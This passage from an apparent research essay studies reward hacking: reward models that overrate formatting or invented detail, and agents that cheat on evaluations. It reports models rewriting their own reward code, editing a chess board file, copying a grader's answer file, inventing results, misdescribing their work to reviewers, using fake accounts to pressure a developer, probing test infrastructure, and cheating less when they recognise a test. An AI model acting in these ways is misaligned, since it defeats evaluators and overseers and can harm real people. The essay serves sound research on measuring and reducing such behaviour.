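| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 420 | 41% → 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 847 | 41% → 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 308 | 35% → 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 553 | 35% → 2% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the Llama language model's higher indices to its weaker start, which left training with less real quality to add.

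Gold reward levelled off but did not collapse. It fell from its peak by at most 0.10 standard deviations, a drop the researchers call deadweight loss. They attribute the small size of this loss to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When they loosened the penalty in an exploratory run, the loss was 0.067, against at most 0.007 under two tighter settings. Because the losses were small, they regard the rent as mostly a transfer. On about two-thirds of prompts, judges from the unrelated Gemma family also preferred the Qwen model's answers after it was trained against the Qwen reward model, so part of the gain was real.

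But an average can stay steady despite serious losses. The Llama model that trained against the Llama reward model stopped answering nearly all factual questions, yet its gold reward barely changed.

Gold reward can also fall instead of leveling off. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters to satisfy lists of criteria. A weaker model judged the answers during training, and a stronger one provided the gold score. On medical questions, the largest model's gold score peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score rose to 72 percent. On science questions, its gold score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak. Rent in these runs came with a real loss of quality, as it had for Gao and colleagues.

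### What the reward models paid for

To find the sources of rent, Wang and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt with nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy scores. Any difference between two such answers may be something the proxy overrates. They then wrote eight rules that each remove one feature from an answer, such as its formatting or its disclaimers, and leave the other words unchanged. If removing an answer's formatting lowers its rent by 0.3, the formatting accounted for 0.3 of the rent.

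Formatting accounted for 35 percent of the added rent when both models were Qwen. Under the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4 percent and lists of outside resources for about 5 percent. All eight rules together explained 6 to 30 percent. Length was associated with 14 to 30 percent, but this is a correlation and overlaps with the effect of formatting. At least half of the rent therefore came from something else, which two tests of what the answers claimed help explain.

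In the test with made-up studies and towns, the Qwen reward model scored invented details above honest uncertainty before reinforcement learning, by 0.46 standard deviations for one starting model and 0.73 for the other. Both models then learned to invent details almost every time. The Llama reward model came to favour answers that deflected the question. It scored invented details about half a standard deviation below honest uncertainty among the answers of the Qwen model trained against it.

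These score differences don't always predict the effect of training. The Llama reward model also scored invention 0.56 higher in the starting Llama model's answers, but training against it made that model invent far less often, possibly because deflection scored even higher.

The other test was for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The researchers asked the models 300 factual questions, sometimes adding that the user believed a wrong answer. Responses that agreed with the wrong answer had gold scores 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than other responses, but about the same proxy scores. Sycophancy therefore had high rent, but training did not make it more common, presumably because agreeing with the user did not raise the proxy score. The same models might have become much more sycophantic under a reward model that gave agreement higher scores.

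There is some evidence that larger models respond to similar incentives. In three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during training on preferences. It then stayed level through a final stage that rewarded verifiable answers and used no reward model.

### Better evaluators and related evaluators

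Reward models trained on more comparisons were much harder to game. With best-of-n selection from 64 answers, the average index across all nine combinations fell from 0.42 with 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. The researchers did not repeat this test with reinforcement learning, which can find flaws that selection misses because it isn't limited to answers the starting model already writes.

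More data does less to raise the best quality that training can reach. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold evaluator. Their theory, which fitted the results closely, is that the attainable gold gain grows roughly in proportion to

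- √(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When data is the limit, going from 5,000 comparisons to 80,000 raises the ceiling by only about 15 percent. A developer who wants to make good use of one more unit of divergence needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

A reward model may be biased towards language models built on the same base, much as a regulator who used to work in an industry may be too friendly to it. The base does affect how a reward model scores answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama model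 preferred "Freedom".

Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than other answers. This gap existed before any optimisation and barely changed as n rose to 256 in best-of-n selection. Shared pretraining therefore raised the starting score, but it gave related models no measurable further advantage under optimisation. With best-of-n selection, the capture index differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between related and unrelated pairs. With reinforcement learning, at a KL divergence of 4, the estimated difference was 0.002 (95 percent interval −0.10 to 0.10).

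A fixed premium has no effect on this kind of training, because the algorithm compares answers that the same language model wrote. The premium matters when a judge chooses between agents from different model families, as the scheduler with 1,000 GPU-hours might. If two equally good proposals get independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, a premium of 0.1 raises the favoured agent's chance of winning from 50 to about 53 percent.

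### How to repeat the measurement

A developer can apply the same method to other systems:

1. Choose a gold measure that plays no part in training.
2. Score the starting model's answers with both measures, and use the averages and standard deviations to put them on one scale.
3. At regular intervals, score the same new answers with both.
4. Report both gains as well as the index, over the whole run and over recent steps.
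5. Compare answers that have equal gold scores but different proxy scores, then remove suspect features one at a time.

Keeping the gold measure out of training is essential. In their separate audit experiments, Wang and colleagues fed some gold scores back into the reward, so they needed outside judges to assess the results.

Labelled answers, hidden tests or repeated experiments can serve as the gold measure instead of a reward model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used labelled answers to test a legal reasoning model. Proxy reward climbed during training, but on 320 held-out examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right. The answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal phrasing. For coding agents, *SpecBench* (2026) subtracts the score on hidden tests from the score on tests the agent can see. The 90th percentile of this gap rose by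 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The scheduler could independently repeat a random sample of the winning experiments and compare the results with its judge's scores.

Gaps and indices from different systems are hard to compare. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the gap between proxy and true reward depends on the units and zero point of each score. The capture index doesn't depend on the zero point, but it still depends on the units. In the worked example, doubling the scale of the proxy would change the index from 0.4 to 0.7. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by checking only whether gold reward falls while proxy reward rises, a pattern that a fixed bias in either judge can't cause.

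An index of exactly 1 means that gold reward didn't change, so it is the same in any units. Wahi describes such a case, which involved no retraining. A new prompt that copied a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23 to 80 percent, but the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

Before training, developers can also calculate how strongly a reward model's score responds to each quality of an answer, then ask experts how much that quality should count, as Wang and Huang suggest. These checks need repeating because the features that carry rent can change. When both models were Qwen, formatting carried negative rent at step 100, but by step 600 it carried more rent than any other feature that the rules removed.

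### How the measurement can mislead

A model can have an index above 0 without having learned a trick. Selecting answers for high scores on a noisy measure will pick some that were merely lucky, which Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart. The proxies in the reinforcement learning runs had a correlation of about 0.71 with gold reward. If both scores follow bell curves with that correlation, answers that score one standard deviation higher on the proxy average only 0.71 standard deviations higher on gold reward, so the index is 0.29. Best-of-n selection at a KL divergence of 4 gave similar indices, between 0.24 and 0.37 across the four combinations of Qwen and Llama. Best-of-n selection is therefore a more informative baseline for reinforcement learning than zero. At the same divergence, reinforcement learning had a lower index than best-of-n in three of the four combinations. Its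 high final indices came after the language models had moved much further from their starting points.

The gold reward is a model, and the proxies learned from its labels. The index therefore measures how badly a proxy copied the gold models and misses any error the proxy shares with them. Wang and colleagues checked the gold reward against two Gemma judges, which agreed with it on about 86 percent of pairs. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91 percent. This agreement is reassuring about random error, but it is weaker evidence against blind spots that many models share.

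Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where the grading criteria hid a decline in quality. They trained a model to write medical answers that met lists of requirements, then had three leading models judge its answers against the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 86 percent of prompts when they used the lists, but preferred the original on 78 percent when they didn't. About 90 percent of the weight in the lists went to things an answer should include, and very little to mistakes it should avoid. A gold evaluator that used the same lists would have missed the decline, however capable it was.

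The small size of the language models is another limit, although other studies suggest that size alone may not change the results much. Gao and colleagues found similar overoptimisation in models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by a weak judge that a panel of stronger judges unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points, whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. These comparisons concern the gaming of fixed evaluators, however. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

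*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found no text addressed to the grader, but that may depend on what its reward models happened to score highly. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the bonus at around step 478 of training on instruction-following tasks. It then scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without it. A bonus for particular words took only about 116 steps to exploit. Behaviours that rarely accompanied good answers early in training took longer to learn, so a 600-step run may end before a model learns that addressing its grader raises its reward.

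## How to read the record of agents gaming their evaluators

The rent that Wang and colleagues measured came from gaming a fixed reward model. Agents with tools can also search the web, read files, write to people, and sometimes edit the program that grades them. Tests of single agents therefore bear on whether agents go beyond gaming to manipulation or tampering, and whether they do so more as they become more capable.

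### Findings up to 2025

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, it could earn a high score by agreeing with the user's politics. In a later one, it could do so by altering a checklist to hide work it had not done. After training, the researchers gave the model access for the first time to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about one in 730), and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. Training that rewards mild gaming can therefore lead to tampering, although it rarely did in this experiment.

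In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval, then gave human raters a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, raters accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on questions about long passages and 18 points more often on programming tasks. The models had not become better at either task. This counts as manipulation, even though nobody set out to teach the models to mislead, because the raters would have given lower scores if they had known the answers were wrong.

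METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, found cheating in OpenAI's o3, a commercial model that was not trained for an experiment. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that o3 cheated in about 30 percent of attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1 percent of attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the gap arose partly because agents could read all the scoring code on the research tasks.

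### What the 2026 tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tasks in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The rules limit which systems the model may attack and how. A second model read the full log of each run and marked any action outside those limits. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models had cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

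The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI regards the cheating rates it reported as minimums because the monitor misses some cases. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but in some runs a model wrote in its reasoning about whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway.

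Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. AISI cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a case where cheating significantly affected the results. An evaluator who counts a cheated run as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving such runs out could inflate the model's score if the remaining tasks are easier than average.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much cheating can raise scores. The study, done for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Cheating was involved in 37 percent of those passes, or about 15 percent of runs under that prompt. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating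 in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a well-known set of such tasks. The two audits may have differed in their models, rules or thoroughness, so the gap between their results doesn't show that cheating grew fiftyfold.

The models' job in these cybersecurity tests was to break into things, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on more ordinary work, such as processing data and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, the agents had no internet access, and the instructions did not mention cheating or oversight. Cheating rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, or 180 tasks in total. If each task counts once, 13.9 percent is 25 tasks, and a model that cheated on none of the 180 could still have a true rate of nearly 2 percent.

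Some exploits were quicker than doing the task. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to extract identifiers from a large log, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 instead found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, has the widest range of results. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

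| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan uses a broad definition of cheating. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file another team was still using. That agent overstepped its authority, but it need not have fooled or altered an evaluator. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 of its 1,000 GPU-hours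 in *RSI Arena*, so its high cheating rate may partly reflect a tendency to finish quickly rather than a strong drive for reward.

### How far agents go beyond gaming

Much of the cheating in these tests is gaming. An agent that copies a published solution, or reads an answer file it was not meant to see, does not alter the test. Manipulation is also well documented, and some of it is easy to mistake for gaming.

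*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* used eight settings, three of which gave the model a chance to mislead someone. A customer service agent could withhold its rating link from hostile customers, so that most ratings would come from satisfied ones. An email assistant could hide a message recommending a different email assistant. A sales agent short of its quota could record sales that did not count. The sales setting had one of the three highest average rates of the eight. The other five settings involved gaming, such as writing code that satisfied an incorrect test.

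To check that the email assistant was not just discarding unimportant mail, the researchers also showed it a message recommending a replacement for the user's Slack assistant, and counted only how much more often it hid the message about its own replacement. They likewise calculated the customer service result from the difference between hostile and friendly customers. Such comparisons are a good way to measure manipulation because they isolate the part of the behaviour that depends on what the agent stands to gain.

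Invented results are harder to classify. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to build and evaluate a predictive model but handed in made-up accuracy figures and an empty file. The checker tested only for numbers in the right format and a file with the right name. It would have passed the work whether or not the figures were known to be false, so the agent gamed the checker. But a manager who read the same figures and believed them would have been manipulated. In Thaman's chained tasks, agents cheated most often by skipping required steps, for example by inventing intermediate results. The same habit could become manipulation wherever a person relies on agents' reports.

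In a November 2026 test, a model's false account of its work persuaded a human reviewer, for a while, to distrust a correct evaluator. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes running Claude Fable 5.2 through tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. An automated grader marked some runs as cheating, but the model's descriptions of its work made the grader look mistaken. Closer inspection showed that the model had misstated some of the numbers in its code, and that with the actual numbers its solution did something different from what it had described. The post doesn't establish how often this happens, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

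A more serious case came from AISI's tests of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. The case shows a model manipulating a person whose approval it needed, a skill it would also need to capture a human overseer. It was not capture in the strict sense, because the developer was not grading the model.

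A chess experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, is a borderline case of tampering. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how o3, which had to win against a chess engine it could not beat, edited the file that stored the board. The edit left the rules for deciding the winner unchanged but meant that they were applied to a false position. This is closer to presenting false evidence than to changing the score, although an engineer would need to use file permissions to prevent either.

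Clear cases of tampering are harder to count. Thaman and Gray Swan both include edits to scoring code in their definitions, but their headline rates combine these with milder cheating. Many tests also give agents little opportunity to tamper. Thaman's final grader, for example, ran outside the environment the agents could reach. A low rate of tampering in such a test may be due more to file permissions than to the agent's unwillingness to tamper.

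| Finding | Kind of behaviour | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues: a model rewrote its own reward code | Tampering | 45 of 32,768 trials |
| Wen and colleagues: raters accepted more wrong answers after training | Manipulation | 24 and 18 percentage points more |
| METR (2025): o3 exploited flaws in scoring or altered it | Gaming and tampering | About 30% of research tasks, under 1% of software tasks |
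| Palisade: o3 edited the chess position | Manipulation, close to tampering | 88% of runs |
| AISI: five models broke the rules of cybersecurity tasks | Mostly gaming | Every model, some of the time |
| Kouremetis: models looked up or extracted answers | Gaming | 37% of passes |
| Thaman: models took shortcuts in office and programming work | Mostly gaming, with tampering counted in the same rate | 0% to 13.9% |
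| *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* | Gaming in five settings, manipulation in three | Most settings, for every frontier model |
| Gray Swan: agents cheated on ordinary tasks | Mixed, including overstepping authority | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| peralice: Claude Fable 5.2 misdescribed its solutions | Manipulation | No rate given |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 acted outside its test | Includes manipulation of a developer | 9 of 43 runs for all unsanctioned actions |

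These rates have different denominators and come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the three behaviours by frequency. The table is better evidence that each behaviour occurs. Agents in groups have done more. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that cheating can spread from one agent to another, and METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that large numbers of OpenAI agents worked together on ways to fool or tamper with a scorer.

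### Whether cheating rises with capability

AISI found no clear trend in its tests of more capable models cheating more often, whichever company had made them. It concluded that the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, matter a great deal alongside capability.

One kind of training that makes models more capable does seem to increase cheating. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length before it answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of open models from before and after such training. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. The smallest rise was in the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning.

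The increase averaged 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere. All four trained models had practised on maths and coding problems with automatic checks, so they may have learned to exploit flawed checks there. But part of the increase came from greater ability. Some earlier models couldn't get far enough into the more complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat, so their low rates are weak evidence that they were more honest.

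Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share a design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which developers mainly refined on example answers, cheated in 0.6 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 percent. If each of the 180 tasks counts once, that is one task against 25. In the other study, the increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 was only 56 percent. R1 and R1-Zero were trained differently, and the tests also differed, so neither figure can be taken as the general effect of reinforcement learning. None of these comparisons shows which part of the training was responsible.

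Giving the same model more time to reason had a smaller effect. All six models in the experiment cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning, so some cheating may be closer to a habit than to a calculated choice.

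Recent models from some companies cheat less than their predecessors. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 4.1 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5. All the Gemini 4 models had much lower rates than Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results are easier to explain if developers can train against cheating, or at least against the kinds that appear in tests, than if capability by itself makes models cheat more.

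But incidents can get worse even as the rate falls. Rogero concluded from recent evidence that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. AISI expects capable models to find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging, even if they cheat no more often. Suppose one model cheats in 20 percent of runs and its successor in 5 percent, but the successor does ten times as much damage each time it cheats. The expected damage per run is then two and a half times as high. Anyone deciding how much access to give an agent therefore needs to consider the damage per incident as well as the rate.

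### Whether cheating concentrates on impossible tasks

The two-activity model predicts that influence will concentrate on tasks an agent can barely do, and the chess result fits this well. According to Ward, o3 never won a game fairly and hacked the environment in 88 percent of its runs. The earlier model o1-preview tried to hack it in 36 percent of 123 runs. Both faced a hopeless game, so the difficulty of winning can't explain why their rates differed. o3 may have been better at finding a way to hack the environment or more willing to use it.

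One of AISI's most striking cases also involved an evaluation task that the institute had accidentally made impossible. The model kept looking for another way, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but failed, and no information leaked.

Thaman provides broader support, finding that models that rarely or never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Models also cheated more in longer chains of tasks. In chains of five, the average cheating rate was 8.1 percent for full tasks and 2.3 percent for much simpler ones. Thaman suggests that current training suppresses cheating only while models can still find an honest solution.

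Models can decline to cheat even when they have no other way to pass, though how often they cheat varies by model and prompt. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent of impossible coding problems and Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5 percent. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 37.5 and 20 percent, respectively. On impossible tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24 to 31.6 percent.

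Agents also cheat on tasks that they could do honestly. In the run where o3 copied the grader's answers, an honest solution would have taken eight steps, and o3 solved the task honestly once the researchers removed the file. The two-activity model allows for this when influence takes very little effort, so agents may cheat less on a hard task with no easy way to cheat than on an easy task where they can readily find the answers.

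Differences in how the tests detect cheating complicate the comparison. On an impossible task, any pass proves that the model cheated, while on a solvable task a successful cheat may look like honest work. Evaluators will therefore catch a larger share of cheating on impossible tasks. In the coding settings of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, however, harder problems may hide cheating. Each problem included one incorrect test, and a model counted as cheating only if it passed that test and all the correct ones. The easy problems had one of the highest average cheating rates of the eight settings. On the hard problems, a model might have been willing to satisfy the incorrect test but unable to pass the correct ones.

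Comparing solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task would give cleaner evidence, provided that both versions offer the same opportunities to cheat and someone reads every log. Until there are more such comparisons, the evidence supports the modest prediction that difficulty makes cheating more likely, but not the stronger one that agents behave honestly whenever they can do the task.

### Why a falling rate is hard to interpret

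When a new model cheats less than the last one, better training is only one possible reason. The test may have become less tempting, or the model may have recognised it as a test.

Closing off shortcuts can reduce cheating without any change to the model. In Thaman's benchmark, simple measures such as keeping the grader's files out of the agents' reach lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88 percent, with no loss of task success. Those figures imply that the rate fell from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. A developer who repairs a test between two releases could easily mistake the effect of the repair for an improvement in the model.

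A model's cheating rate on a test can also fall simply because the model gets better at the task. Suppose a model cheats on 40 percent of the problems it can't solve and never on the others. If it can't solve half of the problems in a test, its cheating rate is 20 percent. If its successor can solve all but a tenth of them, and still cheats on 40 percent of those it can't solve, the rate drops to 4 percent. To avoid mistaking this drop for a change in behaviour, a developer can report the rate separately for tasks that each model can't solve honestly.

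Automated monitors can also miss cheating, because a model that learns subtler methods will leave fewer signs. Instructions not to cheat can also make cheating harder to detect by changing the method. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt reduced cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent of runs, but models moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Checking only for web searches would have overstated the improvement. Telling four of the models not to cheat made them cheat more often.

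Recognition of the test is the most difficult explanation to rule out. In peralice's experiment, one extra line at the start of the prompt told the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The results for two successive Anthropic models in the same environment were:

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
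| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An evaluator who used only the version with the line would conclude that cheating had fallen by 87 percent from one model to the next. Without the line, it fell by 40 percent. Some of that 40 percent may also be due to Fable 5.2 recognising that it was in a test without being told.

This result comes from one sentence in one environment, and the model may have taken that sentence as an instruction to follow the rules carefully, not just as information. The post's author also had doubts about how to read the results, and withdrew an earlier title that called the model "very, very paranoid". Even so, the earlier model hardly responded to the same sentence, so it is risky to assume that old tests still work on new models.

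Other evidence suggests that models often recognise tests and usually look better as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43 percent of transcripts, investigators found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The essay's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* provides some evidence on direction. Researchers gave models a goal that conflicted with their instructions and planted chances to act on it in four working codebases. Models that recognised the test usually schemed less, although some still acted on the conflicting goal.

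A model's measured cheating rate can fall just because it recognises more tests. Suppose a model cheats in 34 percent of runs when it thinks the work is real and in 7 percent when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises a tenth of tests, its measured rate is about 31 percent. If a later version recognises nine-tenths of them, the measured rate drops to about 10 percent, although the model still cheats in 34 percent of real work.

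Experts can disagree about why models behave better, even when they study the same ones. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than the other models they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

One way to make progress is to use tasks that don't look like traps. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task from an ordinary programming benchmark with flaws in its grading, the model exploited them. It also seemed to exaggerate its results and exploit weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 did. On the tasks designed as traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. Fable 5.2's improvement over Opus 5.5 therefore looks largest where a test is easiest to recognise. That comparison relies on a single ordinary task, so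 evaluators would need to run more of them before drawing a conclusion about the model.

Records of ordinary use would avoid the problem of recognition almost entirely, but they can't show how often agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of AI agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model put 328 of them under sycophancy, 217 under reward hacking and 45 under tampering with tests. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period. People are also much more likely to notice and report a deleted file than a false claim they believed, so successful manipulation is the behaviour most likely to be missing from the collection.

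## What changes when several agents seek the same award

Contest theory assumes that competitors are rivals and act independently. Tests of single agents can't check either assumption. Experiments with groups suggest that rivalry pushes AI agents to seek influence, but also that agents often copy each other, help each other or make deals.

### Debates that only one agent can win

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models discuss a question over several rounds, and each could read what the others had written. In the competitive version, the prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would disappear from the platform. Another model then rated every answer for four behaviours: inflated claims about one's own work, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents, and sycophancy.

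Competition increased these behaviours most on tasks with no correct answer to check against. On open-ended research questions, their overall score rose from 0.25 in an ordinary debate to 1.15 in a competitive one, and on persuasive essays it rose from 0.27 to 1.18. On factual questions it rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. Competition also reduced the factual accuracy of the essays from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

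In some versions, a judge commented publicly after each round. A fair judge who assessed the content reduced the score on essays from 1.18 to 0.71, and sycophancy remained the rarest of the four behaviours. A biased judge praised some agents and criticised others regardless of what they wrote. This made several models much more sycophantic, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, although attacks and inflammatory language still declined. In the two-activity model, good work does not improve an agent's chance of winning under such a judge, so flattery is the only activity that might.

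Agents that judged each other by voting for the worst proposal also competed less aggressively, and their votes broadly matched the models' general quality. But as the rounds went on, more of them voted against an opponent to save themselves. With the fair judge, accuracy on factual questions fell from 20 to 10 percent, perhaps because its comments discouraged the guesses that hard searches need.

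Ma and colleagues repeated the debates with ten models instead of four and concluded that the larger group made little difference. The score per answer fell from 1.15 to 0.89 on research questions, from 1.18 to 0.92 on essays and from 0.19 to 0.11 on factual questions. These results are consistent with contest theory. In Tullock's contest with r = 1, going from four agents to ten cuts each agent's spending by 52 percent but raises the total by 20 percent. In the debates, the score per answer fell by 22 to 42 percent, but that score multiplied by the number of agents rose by 45 to 95 percent.

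That comparison is rough, because some of the six extra models were less competitive than the original four, and boasting ratings don't measure spending. The agents had no budget, so they could boast without giving anything up. Some may also have been playing the role the prompt described.

### Competing for an audience

Rivalry can also shape a model during training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the winning versions, then used GPT-4o to look for problems such as false claims. Problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered five kinds of problem across the two models and two training methods.

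The largest increase was in disinformation in the Qwen model's social media posts, which rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts, or by 188.6 percent. The same training reduced the Llama model's disinformation from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Another result showed more deception with little benefit: one training method raised the share of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented products from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, but the trained model beat its untrained version only 50.1 percent of the time.

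Llama gained more, and people preferred the product descriptions from its trained version in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. But that advantage would last only while rivals lacked the training. Two equally trained sellers would split the customers evenly again while still making the extra false claims.

El and Zou did not compare training with and without a rival, so competition may not have caused their results. Choosing the better of two answers is also a common way to train models on human preferences. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, models trained for approval learned to mislead raters even though they had no competitor.

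Competition for an audience can also produce something useful. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models AI companies that divide their investment among capabilities such as maths and coding. A company's payoff is its average chance of beating another company's model, minus what it invests. The investment improves the AI models, so users gain even if the rankings stay the same. In data from the leaderboard LM Arena, companies improved most in categories where they lagged, while keeping some of their particular strengths. The paper's model would describe rent-seeking if one of the "capabilities" were something voters overrate, such as the length of an answer.

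Adding rivals raises total investment more here than in Tullock's contest. Each new company adds an opponent to beat but makes every comparison count for proportionately less. If identical companies invest equally, these effects cancel out, so each invests the same amount whether it has one rival or nine. Ten companies therefore invest five times as much in total as two. In Tullock's contest with r = 1, ten competitors spend only 1.8 times as much in total as two, because they share a fixed prize.

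### Language models in Tullock's contest

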